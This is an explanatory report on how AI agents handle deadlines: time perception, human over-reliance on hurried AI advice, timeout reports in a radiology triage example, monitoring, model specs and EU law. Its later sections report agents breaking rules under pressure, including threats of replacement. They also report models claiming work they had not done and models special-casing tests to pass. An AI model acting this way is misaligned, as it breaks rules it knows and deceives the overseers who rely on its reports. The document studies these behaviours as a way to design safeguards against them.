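
To stop in time, a model needs some way to track time. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026) points out that a language model sees tokens but not the seconds that pass while it writes them. Models did no better than chance at picking which of two tasks would take them longer when the pairs were chosen so that the harder-looking task was not necessarily the slower one. *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (2025), however, found that models can relate numbers of tokens to clock time, though how well depends on their general reasoning ability.

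*AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on leading agents. It tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on 222 tasks, from exam questions to research projects. Each agent did each task three times from scratch, and each time it was asked to work for the whole of a different stated period. Across the tasks, these periods ranged from one minute to 60 hours.

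| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs within 5% of the requested time | 63% | 39% | 4% |
| Typical factor by which runs missed it | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2.9 |
| Increase in working time when the request was 16 times longer | 12.1 times | 5.0 times | 1.9 times |

Fable mostly took as long as the task seemed to need. It overran the shortest period requested for a task 79% of the time and stopped early on the longest 89% of the time, typically about a third of the way through. In one run with a limit of 75 seconds, it reasoned for ten minutes before it first looked at the clock, started counting from there, and answered after 15 minutes. The difference between Fable and Astra remained when the researchers ran them in each other's software, so it comes mainly from the models.

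Agents that finished on time had not always worked the whole time. Among 158 Astra runs that the researchers could classify, 14 appeared to finish and then explicitly waited for the period to end, and 74 went back over earlier work. Stopping early was often harmless, since scores on nearly two-thirds of the tasks were the same with the longest period as with the shortest. Sometimes it lowered the score, as on one computer task where Fable scored 36% when asked to work for 15 minutes and 100% when asked to work for an hour.

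The prompt specified how long Fable should work but did not say that a late result would be worthless, so the overruns do not prove that Fable would miss a real deadline. They do show that an operator cannot rely on a stated period alone. The early stops do not settle whether agents rush to finish as they approach their context limit, the most text they can take into account at once, because Ofengenden and Andriushchenko compared stopping times with the requested period and not with the space left.

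The agents were also poor at forecasting how long they would take. All three gave a median forecast of 15 minutes, but their median times without a request were 13 minutes for Fable, 10 for Astra and 6 for Sol. Forecasts for single tasks were typically wrong by a factor of 2.6 to 3.8, and most were too long. An agent that used such a forecast to decide whether it could finish before a deadline would often hand over work it had time to do.

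Estimates of elapsed time were much better when the record of the work contained clues such as timestamps. Sol's estimates were then typically within 7%. When the researchers removed the clues, Sol was wrong by a factor of 5.4, and the other two by about 2.6. This test covered only 23 tasks, and most of the error for the OpenAI agents came from short questions. But it suggests that agents work out elapsed time largely from what they can read, which may also explain why the earlier studies disagree.

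Showing agents the time can help, though it may not be enough for every purpose. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026), pairs of agents negotiated the terms of a job. They nearly always reached a deal when the limit was a number of turns, which they could count. When the limit was in seconds, they often did substantially better if the software kept showing them the time left than if it stated the deadline once. According to Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) found that agents kept misjudging when their information had become too old, even when they were given timestamps.

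### Does time pressure lead to broken rules?

An agent under time pressure can also save time by skipping a required check. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) explains that if a limit on time or steps leaves too little room for all the required checks, the agent has to either fail the task or break a rule.

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) measured how often agents break rules under pressure. In each simulated task, the agent had a safe tool, which always returned an error, and a forbidden one, which came with an explicit warning about the harm it would do. If the agent did not use the forbidden tool, it received up to 12 messages of increasing pressure. Some were about a deadline that moved from months away to less than an hour, and others were about financial losses, scarce resources or plans to replace the agent.

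On average across 12 models, agents used the forbidden tool in 18.6% of tasks before any pressure and 46.9% by the end. The rate rose from 2.2% to 10.5% for OpenAI's o3 and from 37.1% to 79.0% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the researchers asked directly whether the tool was allowed, the models answered correctly more than 99% of the time, so ignorance of the rule does not explain these results. Giving the forbidden tool a harmless-sounding name raised the average to 64.2%, although the warning stayed the same.

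These figures probably overstate the effect of pressure. The first one covers a single round, while the second counts a breach in any of up to 13 rounds, during which the safe tool keeps failing. If o3 had a constant 2.2% chance of a breach in each round, and the rounds were independent, it would break the rule in

1 − 0.978¹³ ≈ 25%

of tasks, which is more than the 10.5% observed. Repeated opportunities alone could therefore account for its increase. They cannot easily account for that of Gemini 2.0 Flash, which went from 3.7% to 77.8%, when the same calculation gives 39%. Sending some agents 12 neutral messages would separate the two effects.

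The effect of time pressure is even harder to isolate. The overall figures combine all six kinds of pressure. Sehwag and colleagues report that every kind increased the use of forbidden tools, but their messages about time also mention closer monitoring and the consequences of delay. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the rates may not hold for current ones. More capable models were not consistently safer, which is a reason to test current models rather than assume they have improved.

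*When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026) offers a closer comparison, though it tested targets rather than deadlines. Agents ran simulated businesses in which the target either stayed within reach or became harder every ten periods. In one case, the target for labour costs ended up below the legal minimum wage. Agents with a reachable target never broke the rules. Once agents could no longer meet the target legally, seven of the eight models went from full compliance to violations in 90–100% of decisions within a single phase.

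If deadlines work the same way, moderate hurry may do little harm until there is too little time for the required checks. An operator who allows two minutes for a procedure with three minutes of checks would then make a breach likely, unless the agent is allowed to stop and hand the task back unfinished.

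## Do people decide better when a rushed system admits doubt?

A warning that an answer is doubtful helps only if somebody acts on it, and at a deadline that person is usually in a hurry too. In most experiments, hurried people rely more on a system's advice, even when it is wrong. Warnings help people reject more wrong answers, but the gains are modest, and the clearest experiments on warnings had no deadline.

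### Working against a timer

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues had 316 paid online participants spend 20 minutes prescribing medicines to imaginary aliens. Each alien came with a list of symptoms and a set of rules for choosing a medicine. The best medicine earned a full point, and a second-best medicine earned half a point. About half the participants saw a 60-second countdown for each alien, but they could still answer after it reached zero.

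The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% and a wrong one 20%. Some participants saw its advice together with the question. Others had to give their own answer first and could then change it. The last two columns show over-reliance, the share of second-best or wrong recommendations that people followed.

| Help | Score, no timer | Score, timer | Seconds per alien, no timer | Seconds per alien, timer | Over-reliance, no timer | Over-reliance, timer |
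|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 51% | 86 | 44 | – | – |
| Advice with the question | 77% | 74% | 76 | 41 | 41% | 59% |
| Advice after a first answer | 79% | 76% | 79 | 55 | 36% | 44% |

The timer lowered unaided participants' scores by 15 points, but lowered the scores of those with advice by only three. Unaided professionals can lose even more. In *The PERFORM Study*, medical residents answered 73.2% of questions about obstetrics and gynaecology correctly with unlimited time and 49.6% under a time limit. Over-reliance can therefore be worth accepting. When the advice came with the question, the timer raised over-reliance by 18 points, but the score hardly fell, presumably because people also followed good advice more readily.

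Making people answer before seeing the advice reduced over-reliance under the timer but took 14 seconds longer per alien. At these averages, someone who gets the advice at once treats about 29 aliens in 20 minutes and earns 21.7 points, while someone who has to answer first treats 22 and earns 16.6. The faster worker also loses more points to poor prescriptions (7.6 versus 5.2), so the better choice depends on how much worse it is to treat a patient badly than to leave one waiting.

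Having people answer before they saw the AI's advice helped mainly those who tended to copy it. In an exploratory analysis of hard questions under the timer, participants who over-relied heavily on the AI scored 55% when they saw its advice immediately and 70% when they had to answer first. The other participants did about equally well either way. People who over-relied in the first half of the session tended to do so in the second, so software could in principle identify who should answer first.

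An earlier experiment by the same team found a weaker effect. When 159 people alternated between working with and without the timer, over-reliance on immediate advice rose only from 51% to 56%, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants who had worked with the timer kept up their pace after it disappeared, which may have hidden part of its effect.

### Anchoring on the first suggestion

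Psychologists use the term anchoring for people's tendency to stay too close to the first answer they see. Moving away from that answer takes effort, so a hurried person stops sooner. Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, model this as giving the AI's output too much weight. For a yes-or-no question, a person's final odds are

E^α · A^β · P^γ,

where E is how strongly their own evidence favours "yes", A is how strongly the AI's output favours it, and P is the odds they started with. A rational person uses 1 for all three exponents, while an anchored person has a β above 1.

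Suppose the radiologist starts from even odds, and her own look at a scan favours "no bleed" by 3 to 1. The aid, which is right 70% of the time, reports a bleed. If their errors are independent, the odds of a bleed are 1/3 × 0.7/0.3, or about 0.78, so she should decide against it. With β = 2 the odds become 1.81, so she reports a bleed she would otherwise have ruled out.

Rastogi and colleagues tested whether people anchor less on an AI's prediction when they have more time. They asked 47 online workers to predict whether students would pass a course, and in each trial showed them an AI prediction and gave them 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds. In eight of the 36 trials, the researchers had reversed a correct AI prediction. Participants rejected 48% of these false predictions when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. The setup encouraged anchoring, because the researchers had told participants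 that the AI was 85% accurate when only 58.3% of the predictions they saw were right.

### Professionals

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) tested 28 pathology professionals, just over half of whom had more than 15 years' experience. The professionals estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI's estimate on the screen. Half the images came with a 10-second countdown.

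The researchers measured how far each person moved towards the AI's estimate. If a pathologist first estimates 20%, the AI estimates 40% and the pathologist's final estimate is 30%, the advice has a weight of 0.5. The average weight was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it. This change is small, and a weight near 0.5 roughly averages the two estimates, which is often sensible when they are independent.

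Wrong AI advice overturned right answers equally often with and without the countdown, in 19 of 280 assessments each. Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, a threshold for DNA sequencing. When wrong advice overturned a right answer, the final estimate was off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it, but 19 cases per group are too few to rule out chance. Across all images, the AI still reduced the average error under the countdown from 15.3 to 12.2 points.

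Wrong advice can mislead professionals much more than this. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The most experienced rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the rest.

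Expertise seems to protect people only partly from wrong AI advice in other fields too. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of tutoring decisions, when the AI's label was wrong, online participants were wrong 75.5% of the time and professional tutors were wrong 66.0% of the time. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), a language model raised the accuracy of 46 physicians from 70.8% to 82.6%. But when the model was wrong, physicians who had the right answer gave it up about a third of the time.

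The evidence that time pressure increases reliance on AI is not uniform. *Offloading Score* (2026) calls it "robust" and uses the effect to check its own measure of reliance. But Rosbach and colleagues cite a study by Rieger and Manzey in which people relied less on automation when time was short. Swaroop and colleagues cite work by Cao and colleagues, who had people answer before they saw the AI's advice. When people had less time to reconsider, they usually relied on that advice less.

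Anchoring could explain Cao and colleagues' result, because people who have already answered may stick to their own answer when hurried. However, *Cognitive Frame and Time Pressure as Moderators Of Clinical Reasoning*, a study of emergency physicians working without AI, found that the framing of a case affected their diagnoses but time pressure did not.

### More time for doubtful answers

If hurrying makes people copy a system's wrong answers, the system could give them more time when its confidence is low. Rastogi and colleagues tried this with 479 online workers, using the same task of predicting students' results. The AI was right 60% of the time and had less information about the students than the participants did.

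| What participants got | Right when the AI was wrong with low confidence | Right overall |
|---|---|---|
| No AI prediction, 25 seconds | 61.8% | 61.9% |
| AI prediction, always 17.5 seconds | 36.4% | 61.5% |
| AI prediction, 10 or 25 seconds at random | 36.2% | 61.1% |
| AI prediction, 25 seconds if confidence was low and 10 if high | 37.5% | 61.0% |
| The same, with a label saying "low" or "high" | 43.8% | 61.9% |

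Extra time alone made almost no difference. When people had both extra time and the label, they corrected more of the AI's mistakes on uncertain predictions, but they still did 18 points worse on those trials than people who never saw the prediction. No group had the label without extra time, so the experiment cannot show whether the label would have worked alone. Overall scores were nearly the same in every group.

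Unexplained changes in the time limit may also have made people trust the AI less. Participants who got extra time without the label agreed with 84% of the high-confidence predictions, compared with 88% in the other two groups without labels. Rastogi and colleagues suspect that these participants underrated the AI because they spent most of their time on its weakest predictions.

Radiologists appear to divide their time in a similar way in practice. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, they spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations the AI had tagged as normal, 30 seconds on those it had left unclassified, and 99 seconds on those where the software's safety net applied. The tags may not have caused all of this difference, since an examination the AI tags as normal is probably also easier for a radiologist to read.

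AI help can make decisions both faster and more accurate. In *Towards Precision Therapy in Hepatocellular Carcinoma* (2026), it reduced the average time senior doctors took to choose a treatment for liver cancer from 59.2 to 27.4 seconds, and their accuracy improved.

### A sentence, a number or a shortlist

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, gave 404 online workers eight yes-or-no medical questions with no time limit. Most participants also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, four of which were right. For some participants, half of the AI's answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but". For others, the phrase was impersonal, such as "It's not clear, but".

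The first-person doubts reduced agreement with the AI from 80.9% to 74.8% and raised the share of right answers from 63.9% to 72.8%. The impersonal doubts raised the share of right answers to 67.9%, an increase that could be due to chance. People who had no AI and nearly always searched the web got 74.2% right, so the first-person doubts mostly undid the harm from using an unreliable AI.

The researchers added the doubts at random, so the wording did not indicate which answers were wrong. Participants benefited from being more cautious about a system that was wrong half the time. The same caution could lower their accuracy if the system were right 95% of the time. Caution also takes time, which the radiologist may not have. Participants who saw a first-person doubt searched the web more often, and an impersonal doubt added about 23 seconds to a question.

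Small changes in how a system words its doubt can greatly change how often people rely on its answers. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% with "I'm pretty sure it's" and 92% with "I'm quite sure it's". They relied on it 68% of the time with the neutral "I would answer it's", so saying "pretty sure" reduced reliance compared with not stating any confidence. If the triage aid introduced every answer at 45% confidence with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", the radiologist might ignore nearly all of them, although nearly half would be right.

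A number avoids this vagueness, but Kim and colleagues note that even experts often misread probabilities. They also cite an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which showing the AI's confidence as a number improved people's performance. It is unclear how well this works for someone with ten seconds to decide.

A shortlist may be easier to use. For the doubtful scan, "immediate or urgent" has an 85% chance of including the right level, while "immediate" alone has a 45% chance of being right. With the shortlist, the radiologist knows to look soon and to choose between those two levels. None of the experiments above compared a shortlist with a single answer under a deadline, so this advantage is only plausible.

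### Telling people that the AI abstained

A system can also withhold its doubtful answer and say only that it has deferred. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) tested this with 198 online participants, who judged whether photographs from the Serengeti contained an animal. Each person saw 80 pictures that an AI had deferred on, with one of four messages. The researchers chose the pictures so that the AI's hidden prediction was right for exactly half.

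On these pictures, participants were right 58.4% of the time with no message and 61.9% of the time when told that the AI had deferred. When the message also gave the AI's prediction, most of that gain disappeared: the averages in the paper imply an accuracy of about 59%.

The prediction did harm because wrong predictions had a larger effect than right ones. Without the notice, a right prediction raised accuracy by 5.1 points and a wrong one lowered it by 8.7. People already tended to agree with the AI where it was right, so its prediction could add little. Where it was wrong, they were close to guessing, which made them easier to mislead.

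Two experts on the photographs took the same test, and they too were more accurate when told that the system had deferred. Bondi and colleagues warn that the results may not hold for other tasks. They suggest that the notice made people expect a difficult picture and concentrate harder. If so, the benefit could shrink under a deadline that leaves no time to look more closely.

These results support withholding the answer when the system's guess is no better than the person's, but not withholding every doubtful answer. When a system is right 75% of the time on cases where the person is right 60% of the time, its answer is useful even if the person will sometimes make a mistake by following it.

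### Warnings that come too often

A warning threshold that seems cautious can produce many false alarms. Suppose the triage aid reads 100 scans and warns the radiologist whenever its confidence is below 60%. It flags 10 scans, and it is wrong about five of them. The hospital then raises the threshold to 95%, and the aid flags 30 more scans but is wrong about only three of those. If she spends 30 seconds checking each flagged scan, the first 10 take five minutes and the other 30 take 15. She also learns that most warnings are false, and may start to skip them.

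The experiments above give only indirect evidence of this kind of fatigue. Kim and colleagues found that people who saw first-person doubts in half the answers rated their willingness to use the system at 2.91 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.25 for those who saw none. This reluctance could lead people to abandon a useful system, but it doesn't show that they stopped noticing the doubts.

Swaroop and colleagues found that people without a timer over-relied on immediate advice more when it came with only about a third of the questions than when it came with all of them. Rare warnings might also influence people more. But the effect on advice disappeared under the timer, so making warnings rare may not be enough to get a hurried person's attention.

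### When reading takes time

A warning takes time to read even when it is correct. Horvitz and Barry (1995), in *Display of Information for Time-Critical Decision Making*, addressed this problem for the NASA Mission Control engineers who monitored the Space Shuttle's propulsion. If something went wrong while an engine was firing, an engineer had to decide quickly whether to keep it firing, stop it or redirect the fuel. Continuing could destroy the engine, while stopping too early could force the Shuttle to ditch in the ocean. The standard screen was crowded with sensor readings.

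Their system, Vista, went into service in 1993. When the probability of a fault passed a small threshold, it showed a shortlist of possible faults with their probabilities and a list of actions ranked by expected value. An early version also expanded the panel for the suspect engine and kept every panel in its usual place, so engineers did not have to search for it.

Horvitz and Barry also worked out when a further piece of information is worth showing. The computer already has all the data, so it can calculate which action an expert would choose with and without that piece. It judges both actions using everything it knows, and counts the delay from reading. If U is the expected value of the chosen action at the time the expert takes it, the net value of the extra information is

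U(with the extra information) − U(without it).

Information that would not change the action has no value, and if delay is costly, showing it does harm.

Suppose the radiologist reads a short warning in four seconds and then chooses the right level 70% of the time. If a right decision scores 1 and each second of delay subtracts 0.01, her average score is 0.70 − 0.04, or 0.66. An extra line explaining that the bright patch may be calcium raises her accuracy to 74% but takes six more seconds to read, so her average score falls to 0.74 − 0.10, or 0.64.

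The aid could do better by showing the line selectively. Suppose the line would change her decision on only 20 of 100 scans, raising her accuracy on those from 50% to 70%. Showing it on each of those scans adds 0.20 and subtracts 0.06, a net gain of 0.14, while showing it on the other 80 only subtracts 0.06. If the aid shows it on just the 20, the average value rises to 0.66 + 0.2 × 0.14, or about 0.69.

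To do this, the aid has to predict what the radiologist would decide with and without the line. Horvitz and Barry's simpler method assumes that the user reasons like the best available expert. They considered this acceptable at Mission Control because only experts made decisions there during flights. For less experienced users, they propose a separate model of what the person believes and is likely to do, which takes much more work to build. They report that experts and trainees were enthusiastic about Vista, but describe no experiment showing that its displays led to better decisions.

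## What should a system tell its overseers when it runs out of time?

By Horvitz and Barry's test, a message is worth reading only if it could change what someone does. A message about a missed deadline usually passes, because some work is unfinished and the reader may be the only person who can finish it.

Suppose the head scan reaches the triage aid at 14:31. When the deadline comes at 14:32, the aid has read 20 of the 32 slices and found no bleed in them. The worklist files the scan as "urgent", the hospital's preset level. The duty radiologist could then receive this report:

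> Time ran out at 14:32. I found no bleed in slices 1–20 of 32, and I have not read slices 21–32.
> My best level so far is "routine", with 60% confidence.
> The worklist has filed the scan as "urgent" by default. You can still change this.
> Duty radiologist, please check slices 21–32 and set the level by 14:46. After that, this request goes to the second radiologist on call.

Or she could receive this one:

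> Head CT analysed. No bleed detected. Priority: urgent.

Each statement in the short report has some basis in fact, but together they mislead her. The aid analysed only part of the scan, and it reported "urgent" because its time ran out, though the word looks like a considered judgement.

### The parts of a timeout report

| Part | What the radiologist can do with it |
|---|---|
| What the aid finished | Avoid repeating it |
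| What it did not finish | Go straight to the 12 unread slices |
| Best answer so far, with confidence | Decide how soon to look |
| Fallback action taken | Recognise that "urgent" is a default |
| What she can still undo | Correct the level before it delays anyone |
| Who must act, and by when | Know that the case is hers until 14:46 |

The report should also say why the aid ran out of time, if the aid can identify the cause, because the remedy depends on the cause. After a network delay, someone can run the aid again. If a patch could be blood or calcium, a person has to look at it. An unanswered request may need a telephone call.

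The radiologist's deadline should come from the patient's needs. Here, the hospital wants someone to check every possible bleed within 15 minutes of the scan's arrival, so the deadline is 14:46. Without a deadline, she would reasonably leave the request until she finished her current case.

An aid cannot write a report after it crashes, so it should save a short progress record after each slice, where the worklist software can read it. If the aid crashes at second 30, the worklist can still show how many slices the aid had read and which level the scan received by default.

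Undoing the fallback is easy here because it changed only a position in a queue. A software agent may leave more to undo. If its time runs out after it has moved 600 of 1,000 customer records to a new database, it has to report which 600 it moved, whether the old copies still exist and when the system will delete them. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave (OpenAI, 2025). Under it, a model should consider, before an irreversible step, backing up the current state and documenting how to reverse what it has done, in case someone shuts it down abruptly.

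### Why an explicit stop is better

If the aid fails without alerting the radiologist, she loses time because she doesn't know that she needs to read the scan. If it returns an incomplete result that looks finished, she also has no reason to check it.

The accuracy figures for the Poitiers detector give an idea of the difference. Suppose the aid has the same sensitivity (0.888) and specificity (0.921), and 14.4% of patients have a bleed. If the aid reads the whole scan and finds nothing, the probability of a bleed is

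0.144 × 0.112 / (0.144 × 0.112 + 0.856 × 0.921) ≈ 2.0%.

Now suppose the aid reads only 20 of the 32 slices, and a bleed is equally likely to be in any of the 32. The aid misses a bleed if it lies in the 12 unread slices, or if the aid overlooks it in the 20 it reads. The probability of a miss is 12/32 + (20/32) × 0.112, or 0.445. After allowing for fewer false alarms in the shorter run, the probability that a patient with a result of "no bleed detected" has a bleed is about 7.3%, or one in 14, compared with one in 50 after a full run.

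An explicit stop takes up the radiologist's time. If she spends 30 seconds on the unread slices of each such scan, 100 scans take 50 minutes and contain about seven bleeds. That seems a good use of her time, though a hospital with fewer bleeds might decide otherwise. With the polished report, about 93 of the 100 patients come to no harm, so the staff may use the aid for months before they notice anything wrong.

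### How often models claim work they have not done

Language models can produce such reports without anyone designing them to. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, the safety document it published with the model in August 2025, describes several tests in which a model could not do what the user wanted. In one, the researchers removed the images from questions about charts and counted how often the model answered confidently anyway. In others, they gave it broken browsing tools or programming tasks it could not complete.

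| Share of cases with a deceptive answer | o3 | GPT-5 with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about missing images | 87% | 9% |
| Broken browsing tools | 61% | 11% |
| Programming tasks | 47% | 17% |
| Sample of ordinary ChatGPT conversations | 4.8% | 2.1% |

The missing images are the closest match to the unread slices, because the model lacks the material it needs. The rates for ordinary conversations are much lower, since most users ask for something the model can do. Those rates also cover more than false claims of completion. OpenAI, for example, counted answers that sounded more certain than the model's own reasoning.

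*ImpossibleBench*, a 2025 paper by Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, measures a related behaviour. The researchers changed the tests in programming tasks to contradict the written instructions, so a model could pass only by breaking the instructions, for example by treating the test as a special case. In one version, GPT-5 passed 76% of the time. These passes would have looked like success to anyone who saw only the test score.

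In another version, GPT-5's rate fell from 54% to 9% when the researchers let it stop and flag the problem for a person. Some false reports of success may therefore occur because the model has no acceptable way to fail. A form that requires one of four urgency levels creates the same problem, and the hospital can fix this by adding a fifth option for unfinished scans.

A model's unfinished work can also pass legitimate tests. In August 2025, the evaluation group METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from real software projects. The model's code passed the projects' tests in 38% of attempts, but none of the passing work that METR reviewed was ready to use. Typical faults were missing documentation and too few tests of the new code. METR doesn't say in its review whether the model claimed to have finished these parts, so the 38% figure shows the risk of trusting a test score but can't be read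 as a rate of lying.

All of these models are more than a year old, and none of the tests stopped a model at a deadline. The tests show that false reports of completed work were common enough in 2025 to need checking, but they don't show how often current models would make such reports when time runs out.

### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI replaced its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 with one organised around five values. *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that one of these is honesty, which includes being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. The new version also has a section on human oversight. *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that models should make errors and risks visible and should not evade monitoring, correction or shutdown. These duties support reporting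 a timeout but do not specify what the report should contain.

The October 2025 version came closer to a rule for deadlines. Every grant of autonomy had to include a "shutdown timer", after which the model would stop acting until the user confirmed a new grant. OpenAI also suggested recording the latest permitted time in a fixed field so that software could enforce it. This determined when the model had to stop, but not what it should hand over.

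The same version ranked possible responses from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Chow's rule requires knowing how much worse an error is than an abstention. The ranking gives only their order, so it cannot be used to decide whether the aid should answer at 45% confidence.

In 2026, OpenAI moved its Model Spec section on controlling and communicating side effects from the highest level of authority to a lower one, where users can explicitly override it (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). The change affects what a model does before it stops, because the 2025 version of this section contained the advice on backups and reversal. Mowshowitz regrets the move but reports Claude Opus's view that it makes no practical difference.

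Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) says Claude should be honest about what it did and did not do and how confident it is in its conclusions. If Claude cannot see a way to do a task as specified, it may report that, which Anthropic considers much better than getting around a safeguard. Waiting for a person can waste a lot of time on long tasks, so Anthropic wants Claude to look for ways to keep working, for instance by making its choices clear and easy to reverse. It also wants Claude to take special care before destructive actions.

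Anthropic's constitution covers most of what a timeout report needs, but it has no specific rule for deadlines. Suppose an agent has permission to move a shop's customer records until 18:00, but 400 records are left at that time and the user has not replied. The constitution's advice to keep working productively does not settle whether the permission has lapsed, while OpenAI's 2025 rule would require the agent to stop. Stopping could leave the shop with two incomplete databases, so the agent would have to plan for that well before 18:00.

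Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct in September 2026, which is meant to guide the development of models from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). Microsoft is still seeking feedback on the draft (Woollacott, 2026, *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*). Under the draft, models must fail a task rather than work around the rules (THE Journal, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*).

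Under that rule, an agent that has two minutes for a procedure with three minutes of required checks must not skip a check to finish on time. But it could obey the rule and still fail without telling anyone, so it also needs a duty to report.

All these documents describe intended behaviour, and training achieves it only in part. Anthropic says Claude may not always live up to the constitution. OpenAI has measured how well its models comply with the Model Spec, and its later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s. An operator who needs a report every time should therefore have ordinary software check that one has arrived.

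### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act sets legal requirements for high-risk systems, which include many used in areas such as health care, hiring and policing. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people in charge must be able to detect malfunctions, override the output and stop the system in a safe state. They must also be aware that people tend to rely too much on a machine's answers.

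Article 12 requires the system to log events automatically, partly to help identify situations that present a risk. Developers and the organisations that use the system must generally keep the logs they control for at least six months. These articles set no specific rule for timeouts, but they arguably require the hospital's aid to log them, because the hospital could hardly detect malfunctions if the aid recorded a default level in the same way as a computed one.

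Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. It lists backup or fail-safe plans as one way to achieve this, so a developer could comply by other means.

These duties do not apply yet. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026. The law postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products or serving as their safety components, according to the law firm VdA.

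The triage aid could fall under either date. Annex III lists systems for triaging emergency patients, but software that reads scans is usually also a medical device. A hospital that buys an aid in 2026 should probably write the duty to report timeouts into the contract.

### People who watch many cases

The radiologist needs to know about one patient, but the hospital's technical staff, who may supervise the aid on thousands of scans, need to know how often it runs out of time and whether that is changing. A single timeout report doesn't help them much. During the San Francisco blackout, for example, one car's request for confirmation would have looked routine, and only the number of requests showed that something was wrong.

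The basic measure is the timeout rate, the share of cases that reach the deadline without a decision. Suppose a group of hospitals sends the aid 50 scans an hour and 2% time out, an average of one an hour. If timeouts are independent, the number in an hour follows a Poisson distribution, so the staff can calculate how often a given alarm would go off by chance. The last column assumes a network fault that raises the rate tenfold.

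| Timeouts in an hour that set off the alarm | One false alarm every | Chance of noticing the fault within an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 days | 99% |
| 5 | 11 days | 97% |
| 6 | 70 days | 93% |
| 8 | 11 years | 78% |

A threshold of six is reasonable here. Eight would almost never raise a false alarm, but it would miss the fault in the first hour about one time in five. Timeouts tend to come in clusters, for example when a server restarts, so false alarms would be more frequent in practice than the table shows.

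The count should come from the worklist, which can compare the number of scans that arrived with the number that received a computed level. It should not come from the aid's own reports, because an aid that stops working altogether sends none, and a screen that counts them would then show zero timeouts.

An hourly alarm also misses slow changes. If the rate rises from 2% to 3%, the daily count goes from 24 to 36, which can happen by chance. The weekly count goes from 168 to 252, an increase of more than six standard deviations, so the staff should look at weekly figures as well.

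They should also break the rate down by scanner and type of patient. If a tenth of the scans come from an old machine and 11% of those time out, compared with 1% of the others, the overall rate is still 2%. Nobody could tell from that figure that patients who go to the old machine wait longer.

### Do more reports bury the important ones?

Timeout reports, like warnings, can wear out their readers when they are frequent. OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec raised a similar concern about permission requests, since users who have to confirm trivial actions may get into the habit of confirming everything.

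The objection is a good reason to limit interruptions, but a weak reason to keep fewer records. In the example, the 24 daily reports go to whichever radiologist has the scan, and each specifies an action for the radiologist to take and a deadline. Someone supervising 40 such hospital groups would get 960 reports a day, or one every 90 seconds, if they received them all. That person should see only rates and alarms, with the individual reports kept in a log.

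Grouping messages helps when many scans time out at once. If a network fault makes 30 scans time out, the technical staff need one message about the fault with a list of the scans. The radiologists still need to know which of the 30 to read first, and the aid's partial results can help put them in order. A scan with a suspicious patch in the slices the aid has already read should come before one with none.

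Some timeouts may not justify interrupting anyone. If the aid has read every slice, rated the scan "routine" with 97% confidence and run out of time only while drawing an optional diagram, the scan can go into the queue with a note in the log. The hospital has to set the threshold for interrupting someone itself, and it should occasionally check cases that fall below it, because an overconfident aid's mistakes could otherwise go unnoticed.

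Monitoring also gives the supplier of the aid a reason to hide timeouts. If the hospital judges the supplier by the timeout rate, the supplier can reduce it from 2% to 0.5% by having the aid give its best guess at the deadline in most of the cases that would have timed out. With 1,200 scans a day, that adds 18 guesses. If 45% of them are right, about ten more patients a day get a wrong level, while the figures on the screen improve. The overall error rate rises by only 0.8 percentage points, which is easy to miss.

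The hospital can detect this because a radiologist eventually reads every scan. The worklist should record how long the aid took over each level and how many slices it had read. If levels that arrive in the last second are wrong much more often than earlier ones, the aid is probably guessing when it should report that it ran out of time.

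## How can models be trained to behave well at a deadline?

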